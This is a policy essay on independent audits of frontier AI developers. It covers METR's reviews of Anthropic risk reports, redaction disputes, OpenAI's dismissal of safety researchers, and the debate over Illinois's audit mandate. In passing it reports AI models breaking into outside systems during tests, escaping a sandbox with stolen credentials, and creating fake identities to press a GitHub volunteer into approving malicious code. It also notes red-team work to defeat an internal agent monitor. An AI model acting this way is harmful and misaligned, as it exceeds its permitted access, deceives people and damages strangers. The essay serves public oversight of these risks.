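In October 2025, Anthropic published its first report on the risk of sabotage by its own models, as practice for duties it might later take on under its safety policy. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of a model acting on its own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Anthropic released the report with a review by its own staff and an outside one, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The company gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public version left out. METR warned that its methods would not yet be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

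In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had written one by February 11 and sent the other on March 3, and METR expected the company to revise the public text to match the later version. METR also used its own evidence, including its measurement of the model's time horizon and early results from unreleased tests, which made it less dependent on what Anthropic chose to share.

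METR's May 2026 review is the clearest example of an outsider finding mistakes. Anthropic had argued, based partly on a survey of how its staff used Opus 4.6, that there was very little risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) objected that the survey had too few respondents and answer options, and that METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which would be 5% of the answers in a survey of 20 people. The company had considered only full automation, although AI that greatly sped up human researchers could also be dangerous.

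METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not do such research. An audit that reported only "pass" or "fail" would have left out the most useful part of this review. METR later published an updated version to reflect corrections Anthropic planned to make to its report, but told readers to prefer the original review.

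### Agreement for a different reason

METR's October 2026 review concerned misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend. Anthropic had argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Its case consists of eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide from testers, and that severe misalignment affecting nearly all of a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

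Jurkovic and colleagues, who saw only the internal version of the report, agreed with Anthropic as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Models' time horizons are doubling every few months, so limited capability will probably be the first of these reasons for reassurance to stop applying.

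The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led METR's reviewers to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Without METR's review, even careful readers of the published report could not have known that it gave too favorable a view.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. To its credit, it did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments. But even a rarely used veto can distort the record, because the public may never learn about a review that a company suppressed.

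Anthropic gave up the veto for its next arrangement with METR, which it announced five days before the misalignment review came out. Under the terms described in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The company can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

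Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But the examiners work for the state, and a bank can't end their access by ending a contract.

### How fast is AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

In its most intensive published review of Anthropic, METR examined how much faster the company was improving its models than before, and how much of the change was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. It conducted about fifteen staff interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

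METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

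Other analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or its models were less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. Anthropic's models also now score so high on many of the tests that little room is left to measure improvement.

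METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase in the pace of progress. But the researchers it interviewed reported only "signs of life" that AI might soon contribute on its own to the most important parts of training.

AP (2026) summarized the result as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's narrower estimate covered well-specified tasks, for which success is easy to define, and METR was unsure how closely scores on them reflect real-world usefulness.

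Readers can't check the estimate because Anthropic redacted important intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast training methods are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this material could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable fear for anyone worried about the pace of AI. Secrecy also protects the company's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much of the text was redacted for each reason. METR wrote that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal. It also admitted that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies.

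Anthropic also withdrew a question from the review before METR had reached a conclusion on it. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safer. METR disclosed the change but could not insist on an answer. California's SB 27, the bill on computing power introduced in December, would require an independent check of similar figures.

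METR also reported, as a weakness in its own process, that a member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic during the period, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Few people can do this kind of assessment, so the companies under review will often want to hire those who can.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's access also let it compare what Anthropic had told the public in August with what the company had written privately. In the public report, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the commentator Markus Brinsa (2026) compares this with the private version, where Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2 and thought it more likely too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor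 of 2 overall".

METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's leading indicators from the private figures, and thought "roughly 2" would have been a more informative description than "less than 2". The public sentence matched the company's central estimate, so it was not false, but few readers would have guessed from it that the company thought it might already have passed 2. This mattered because Anthropic's policy sets an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration, and METR thought the July models could plausibly have crossed it.

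An Illinois auditor could face the same question, because the audit covers the act's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Anthropic could cite its central estimate and argue that it had acted reasonably and in good faith. An auditor who saw only the public text would have no reason to raise the matter.

On November 10, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It attributed this to its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not to what it had observed from current ones. The timing suggests METR's work may have influenced this conclusion, but Anthropic was collecting its own evidence and might have reached it anyway.

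### Incidents found along the way

A company may also find problems while preparing evidence for an outside reviewer. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organizations' computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts for METR in August noticed a set that this search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

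Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before, and used its model Claude to examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found no other incidents as serious as the four. This is Anthropic's own account. Its staff might eventually have discovered the gap anyway, but the incident had gone unnoticed for seven months, and METR's request gave someone a reason to look at the right files.

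Outside testers can cause incidents too. The UK AI Security Institute ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 through a hacking exercise with the model's safeguards against cyberattacks switched off and internet access deliberately left on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. Bot Mutiny reported, for example, that the model created fake identities to press a volunteer on the code-sharing site GitHub to approve malicious code. The institute said it had found no evidence of real-world harm.

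The test revealed behavior that a developer would want to know about, but the testers exposed strangers to it. The institute no longer leaves internet access on by default. Rules that give auditors a right to test models should probably also require them to contain those models.

### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI has mainly let outsiders examine particular models and incidents. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, the published version omitted details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. Lucas Sato of METR said that none of this affected the conclusions. The omissions were minor compared with those in the assessment of Anthropic's research a year later.

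In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. The investigators had only six days on site and could not query the main model. But METR's Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, says a careful reader of the report can interpret the evidence about as well as she can. The team published its methods, but not its code or prompts.

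METR also spent three weeks inside OpenAI with Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, looking for ways to defeat the system that monitors the company's internal agents. They found vulnerabilities in the system as it stood on or before July 21. OpenAI said it had patched the ones that affected systems in use, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR had not verified this. Without a second visit, the public has to rely on OpenAI's statement about the patches.

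Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the review for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR examined the risk of "rogue deployment", in which AI agents run inside a company but outside its control. Except where the report states otherwise, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Reviewing several companies at once lets an evaluator see whether a weakness is unique to one of them. It also makes it harder for a company to dismiss a criticism as unreasonable when a rival has met the standard.

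### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. A week later they denied any wrongdoing in an open letter to the company's safety oversight groups, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

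Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, which was then a large part of the dispute over how much outsiders should see. He said that talking to METR was his job and that the company gave him no further details. Balesni worked with other companies on making sure AI models' behavior could still be monitored. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

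OpenAI said an investigation found that the researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported. The company did not publicly identify the information or policies involved.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company must be able to discipline employees who mishandle secrets, even while talking to an evaluator. But whoever is right, the effect on other staff may be much the same, because employees who don't know exactly what they may disclose will tend to share less than they are allowed to. The three researchers feared that communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly.

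This matters to an evaluator because much of what it learns comes from people. Suppose a researcher knows that the company ran a test twice and reported only the better score. Before the dismissals, she might have mentioned it over lunch. Afterward, she might ask a lawyer first, or wait to be asked about a second run that the evaluator doesn't know exists. The evaluator would still have its laptop, office and list of documents, but it couldn't tell that anything was missing.

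Developers could reduce this problem by agreeing in writing with the evaluator, before work starts, on what staff may discuss without permission. Anthropic's terms with METR partly do this by encouraging employees to share information as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. The Illinois act protects employees who report dangers, but a routine answer to an auditor's question might not count as a report.

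### What the reviews leave unproven

Some critics doubt that METR can be a real check on the companies. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small, and dependent on access that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed connections of a kind that might require an accountant to step aside from an audit: some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a shared center that also hosts some of those employees.

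METR criticized Anthropic in October and November, after Gyges wrote in September, which is some evidence that friendship has not stopped METR from criticizing the company. The criticisms don't address the point about authority, which the abandoned check on computing power illustrates well.

Cotra instead worries that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague for anyone to verify cleanly. She would rather have outsiders gather new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators as well as the companies, and developers could learn from one another's methods. By that standard, the GPT-5 evaluation did better than the far more intensive assessment of Anthropic's research.

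The reviews show that outsiders can catch counting errors, weak arguments and overly reassuring statements by some of the best-informed companies. None of the reviews measured whether harm fell. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed part of their training in 2026 to improve safety, but Cotra describes this as a response to the year's incidents, so the slowdown can't be attributed to the reviews.

Generalizing from companies that volunteered is also risky. A developer with something serious to hide would be less likely to invite METR in, so the problems found so far may be milder than those an auditor would find elsewhere. A company forced to accept an auditor may also answer questions as narrowly as its lawyers allow. Anthropic's staff helped METR find its way around the company, and an Illinois auditor might not get such help.

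There is even less evidence on the kind of check Illinois will require. By 2025, Anthropic and G42 had promised regular outside checks of whether they followed their own frameworks. Neither appears to have published a completed one by early December 2026. The auditors that six companies promised to hire under the White House accord might produce the first, but the companies have not promised to publish the results.

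## Should audits be compulsory?

Some developers already allow outside reviews, and Anthropic has given METR better access than Illinois guarantees auditors. The dispute is therefore about what a legal duty would add to voluntary reviews and what harm it might do.

### What a legal duty would add

Supporters of a mandate first point to a conflict of interest. A company that has spent a billion dollars on a model also decides whether the model is too dangerous to sell, and then explains that decision to the public. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer accepts the premise, writing in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that "frontier laboratories largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks". Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea of IVOs, wrote more bluntly in a Washington Examiner op-ed, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, that "we are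 flying blind". Self-reporting also hurts honest companies, because they can't prove that their reports are more reliable than anyone else's.

That is a good reason for outside reviews, but companies could arrange them voluntarily. The case for making them compulsory depends on what happens when a company doesn't want one. Anthropic withdrew a question about computing power from METR's assessment, and OpenAI gave investigators only six days of access, which didn't include the main model they were investigating. Either company could have refused the review altogether. Under a mandate, a company can still make an auditor's work difficult, but it can't skip the audit in a year when it has more to hide than usual.

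Critics can answer that voluntary reviews have started sooner and gone deeper. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from September 2026, urges developers to start hosting evaluators now, with continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least quarterly. The first Illinois reports may not appear until 2029. A company that must pay for an annual audit might decide that the legal minimum is enough and offer METR less. Nobody knows yet whether this will happen. But the law doesn't prevent deeper reviews, and the possibility that companies will do less is a reason to raise the minimum rather than have none.

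Requiring all large developers to publish audits could also protect companies that choose strict auditors. Suppose one company publishes a strict audit listing four lapses, while a rival with just as many lapses publishes nothing. The first company looks worse to customers and investors, but it would be at less of a disadvantage if both had to publish. That disadvantage could be expensive for companies seeking investors, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

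This argument holds for companies the law can reach, but only if auditors are about equally strict. Otherwise, the rival could hire a more lenient auditor and look better, and a common duty would do little for the careful company. Developers with no American business could ignore an Illinois fine, and Lehane expects models from around the world to come closer to the frontier.

### Auditing without agreed standards

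Opponents in Illinois mainly objected that nobody knows how to do these audits. Bos (2026), testifying for the technology trade association NetChoice, wrote in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Opposition Testimony*: "Companies cannot comply with auditing standards that do not yet exist." She asked legislators to delete the audit clause, or at least to commission a study first and delay the requirement until auditors and standards were in place. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, said that no American company was accredited to audit frontier models (The Center Square, *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern*, 2026). John Curran, the Republican leader in the state Senate, said he saw nothing in the bill to stop his next-door neighbor from being an auditor (Schweikert,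 *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, 2026).

Legislators answered Curran a week later by adding the test of demonstrated competence. Scott Wisor of Secure AI answered Kudon by pointing to specialist evaluators and to traditional auditors such as Deloitte and KPMG. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the objection weak because companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare and the audit checks only whether a developer followed its own framework. It suggests that the Illinois emergency agency publish nonbinding guidance on what an adequate audit involves, which would address part of Bos's complaint without new legislation.

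Some supporters go further and say the law has to come first. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, an essay on the New York law, argues that a legal duty to assess adequacy "needs to precede that rulemaking, rather than wait for it". Europe's experience with large platforms partly supports this. Nineteen services published audits in the first round, even though some of their duties were very open-ended, so Bos was wrong to call such audits impossible. But many of the auditors avoided the hardest questions, so the first audits may well be poor.

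She also asked whether a 0.1% or a 0.01% chance of catastrophe would be reasonable. Only an adequacy reviewer would have to answer that, so the objection is strong against a compulsory adequacy review but much weaker against a compliance audit.

If audits wait for better standards, auditors may have to start learning their trade on far more capable models. In 2025 a draft of California's SB 53 put off audits until 2030 to give auditors time to emerge, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. If the time horizon of the best models keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about a hundredfold between January 2028 and January 2030.

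### False confidence

Governor Newsom worried that SB 1047 would give the public a false sense of security, and Bos called the Illinois audit "theater". Some critics who want much tougher oversight share the concern. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examined AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators wrote for themselves. He found that its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also can't stop evaluators from softening their findings in the hope of being invited back. A mandate that relied on such evaluators would officially recognize them as independent.

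Clean audit reports can mislead readers when auditors miss most violations. Suppose three of ten developers have broken a serious promise, and auditors clear all seven compliant companies but catch only one of the three violators. Nine companies get clean reports, and seven of them, or 78%, deserve one. Before the audits, a reader who knew nothing about the individual companies would have given each a 70% chance of being compliant. The audits have exposed one violator but given the reader only slightly more reason to trust the other nine companies. A reader who treats a clean report as near proof of compliance will be badly overconfident about the two violators the auditors missed.

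The harm from this false confidence depends on how many violations auditors catch and how many readers think they catch. Illinois partly addresses readers' expectations by requiring auditors to describe their methods and the information they reviewed. But it doesn't require anyone to re-check the audits, so nobody will know how many violations the auditors miss. The objection holds against the Illinois act as written. It is less convincing as an argument for having no audits, because a company's own reassuring report, which nobody would have checked, can also create false confidence.

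CDT, which works on civil rights and civil liberties in technology, focuses on how audits are designed. In September 2026 it set out eight conditions for effective third-party assessment. It warned that a badly designed system could miss the most important ways that risks arise, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. Illinois is open to the second criticism, because its audit covers only catastrophic risk and would not check whether a model is biased against job applicants. Whether the audit protects companies more than the public will depend partly on whether courts and customers treat a clean report as proof of reasonable care.

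### What it would cost, and whom

No frontier developer has published the cost of a compliance audit, so any estimate needs assumptions. If the auditor charges $2 million and the company spends the same amount on its own staff and lawyers, roughly the proportion that an older survey found for audits of financial controls, the total is $4 million. That is 0.8% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. If an audit costs three times as much for a company with $30 billion in revenue, the $12 million is 0.04%. The smaller company would spend 20 times as large a share of its revenue, though 0.8% is very unlikely to put it out of business.

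Testing could make audits more expensive. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 worth of credits for running an AI model, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Ten investigations of that size would double the smaller company's cost. OpenAI gave METR the credits for free, which left METR dependent on the company it was investigating. A mandate that included testing should probably make the developer pay for a fixed amount of computing power and let the auditor decide how to use it.

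Kudon told Illinois senators that audits would be an "expensive requirement" for startups with few or no lawyers. The $500 million revenue threshold mostly meets this objection, because it exempts such startups. His argument that $500 million is "actually not that much money" in a fast-growing industry is stronger, because a fixed threshold will cover more companies each year, including some that are far from leading the field. The federal FRONTIER Act covers companies with just over $50 million in revenue if they have spent $1 billion on AI. For a company just above both thresholds, a $4 million audit would equal 8% of revenue but only 0.4% of AI spending.

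Bos predicted that developers and investors would prefer states with clearer rules. Moving to one would achieve little, since the act is aimed at OpenAI and Anthropic even though their headquarters are in California.

Legal exposure is a more serious drawback. A company with a large legal department can prepare for a plaintiff to quote its audit report in court, but a smaller rival may have to settle. Exposure also gives all companies a reason to promise less, because Illinois punishes developers for breaking their promises but not for making weak ones. If companies respond by weakening their frameworks, the mandate could reduce safety even if every auditor is excellent. Legislators could limit this by having an official set minimum requirements for frameworks, as the FRONTIER Act would. Illinois lists the topics a framework must cover but doesn't say how demanding the promises on each must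 be, so companies could still weaken their frameworks there.

### Freezing poor methods

In *What They're Saying*, published by the Office of Lori Trahan, Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, argues that AI changes faster than legislation and that an audit designed for this year's models may be useless for next year's. He therefore opposes detailed rules but supports the federal bill. He wants competing verifiers to update their methods while the government holds them accountable for results.

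The Illinois act doesn't name any tests, so its text does little to fix audit standards in place, but early practice may do more. If the first auditors interpret "substantially complied" generously, later ones will have precedents to cite, and companies will object to anyone stricter. Jonathan Iwry of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab welcomes the act, but he told Schweikert that such modest standards might get "locked in as the long-term norm". The state agency can recommend changes in its yearly reports, but legislators can ignore them. An expiry date on the audit clause would force legislators to look at the evidence when deciding whether to renew it.

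### Government inspectors instead

If the main problem with private auditors is that the companies they audit hire them, the government could do the audits itself. OpenAI's plan for federal regulation, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), would instead build up a private industry of assessors certified by CAISI, the federal testing body. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argues in a critique of the same title that a government team could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier laboratories.

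Using government inspectors looks feasible. Eight for each of five laboratories, at $300,000 per inspector, would cost $12 million a year, about an eighth of what the June draft of the federal bill would have authorized for CAISI. Government inspectors don't depend on the companies they inspect for business, and the best evidence that outside checks prevent harm comes from randomized government inspections of workplaces.

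Hiring those 40 people would be harder than paying for them. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, argues that a market of licensed verifiers would attract former AI lab engineers and insurance experts who might never join a government agency. It traces the idea to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, in which the government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete to meet them. But competing inspectors benefit from being strict only if someone punishes the lenient ones, as New York's emissions garages showed. Each customer would also have a lot of power over the verifiers, because there would be only five or ten customers.

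Government checks can be weak too. OpenAI's plan includes compulsory testing by CAISI before the most capable models are released, but CAISI could only recommend changes, not block a release, and the company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. As the Institute for Security and Technology points out, the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. An administration that wanted faster releases could get them by leaving CAISI posts empty. It could also treat a company leniently because it used that company's models, or harshly because it disliked the company.

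Private auditors seem adequate for checking whether a company kept its promises, if someone re-checks their work. Judging whether a risk is acceptable is closer to making policy, and officials who answer to voters have a better claim to that job than a firm the developer hired.

### What California can verify without an audit

Others would rely on disclosure, whistleblowers, lawsuits and insurance. California's SB 53 is the best test of the first two because it has been in force since January 2026 and requires no audit. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the law is meant to have companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies have power to verify what the companies say. Lawmakers who act too early may entrench bad rules, while those who wait may leave people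 unprotected. The report calls this an "evidence dilemma" and presents SB 53's approach as an answer, because disclosure gives lawmakers evidence for the next law.

Officials may not be able to tell from published documents whether a developer kept its safety promises. A developer might promise to test every model for knowledge useful in making biological weapons, then skip the test for one of them. Anyone could check that the company had published a framework and released its transparency report on time. A careful reader could also notice that a test in the previous report was missing from the new one. But if the company wrote in both reports only that it "assessed biological risks", the public could not tell that it had skipped the test. Officials could ask about it, but they would need some reason to.

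*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the state attorney general, and may happen only in egregious cases. The expert report on which California based the law said much the same: "Transparency alone is insufficient". It gave the example of the tobacco industry, which distorted public understanding of existing evidence.

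Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 as a first step, but they too want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models. They say the law's effectiveness will depend on several decisions, including how detailed the frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports. Of these, the level of detail probably matters most for verification. If a framework names a test and a passing score, officials in California and auditors in Illinois could both easily see when a later report leaves them out.

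Whistleblowers can reveal things that a company has hidden from an auditor. But someone has to know about the violation and be willing to risk a career over it, and the dismissals at OpenAI may have made people less willing. Incident reports come only after something has gone wrong, and they depend on a definition of a reportable incident, which can take years to settle. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and four years later the definition was still not settled, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

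Liability appeals to people who distrust both auditors and regulators. If a company has to pay for the harm it causes, it has a reason to find the best safeguards itself, and no official has to specify them. This works for harms the company can afford to pay for. But suppose a company with $5 billion to lose has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $5 million. A safeguard that removed the danger for $20 million a year would benefit the public by five times its cost, yet the company would save money by not buying it.

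Compulsory insurance could make up some of the difference, since insurers would charge careless companies more. But insurers have no history of AI catastrophes to base prices on, and some want to exclude AI risks from their policies. Victims also need evidence to win in court. *Liability Rules and Standards*, from the US communications policy agency NTIA, notes that disclosures and other information about AI systems can make cases easier to bring. An audit report is one source of such evidence, so liability works better alongside audits than in place of them.

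### Who took which side

OpenAI and Anthropic, which would both have to pay for audits, supported the Illinois bill, as did Secure AI. Anthropic says it was the first to back it, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*. The technology industry groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. TechNet, a network of technology executives, objected that auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, Dougherty reported. Other developers' positions are harder to infer. NetChoice says its testimony doesn't necessarily represent its members, and although Google and Meta have agreed to hire auditors under the White House accord, that doesn't mean they accept a legal duty to do so.

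The June draft of the federal bill drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Safety advocates responded much better to the July version, the FRONTIER Act. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". AVERI and the advocacy group Encode AI also praised it, though both wanted changes. AVERI asked that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. TechNet neither endorsed nor opposed the bill and described the June draft as a constructive starting point.

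OpenAI endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act on September 15, including compulsory third-party audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as the company's first support for a federal mandate for such audits. OpenAI's June plan had proposed annual audits without backing a particular bill. Lehane wrote that the company now also supported some California bills it had not endorsed before, because of a recent jump in what AI models could do.

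The companies have their own interests in supporting audits. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, writes that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. OpenAI's plan would override state laws on the same risks and let developers decide whether to release a model. According to Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, OpenAI's president has also helped fund a super PAC, a political spending group, that favors having federal law override state AI laws. Anthropic was among those who recommended or requested changes to the Illinois bill in May. Those amendments made the rules on auditors stricter but also gave developers more control over what the state could read, and it is not clear who asked for which change.

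Other groups also have interests. NetChoice's members may prefer to avoid the cost of audits. Specialist evaluators would gain customers from a mandate. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argued that the White House accord has a giant loophole, and the article disclosed that her firm sells accredited AI assurance services. Fathom takes no money from corporations, but it has promoted the IVO model for years and wants it to succeed. One of the Carnegie report's writers now works at Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53, and one of its advisers works at OpenAI.

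Self-interest doesn't make an argument wrong. It matters more when someone makes a factual claim that others can't easily check, such as an audit firm's assurance that it has enough qualified staff. A statement can also be more credible when it goes against the speaker's interest. Two of the companies that would have to comply with the Illinois bill supported it, which is good evidence against NetChoice's claim that compliance is impossible. It is much weaker evidence that a smaller competitor could afford to comply.

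### The facts in dispute

People would disagree much less about compulsory audits if they knew what share of serious violations a company-paid auditor catches. Illinois could find out by paying a second team to repeat part of a few audits. If these re-checks showed that auditors found nine in ten violations, there would be much less reason to fear that audits create false confidence, but if auditors found only one in ten, supporters of audits ought to prefer government inspectors.

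It also matters whether a mandate makes companies promise and share less. Researchers could count the specific, testable commitments in each framework before January 2028 and again a year or two later. They would need to account for changes made for other reasons, since Anthropic rewrote its policy months before Illinois passed the law. They could also check whether evaluators such as METR keep their current access.

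Finally, the sides disagree about whether requiring audits will produce competent auditors or let weak firms take the work and set the standard. The first evidence will come when developers choose their auditors for 2028. If several qualified firms compete for each contract, Bos's warning will look exaggerated. She will have been largely right about the timing if developers can find only one or two qualified firms, or hire firms with no experience of frontier models.
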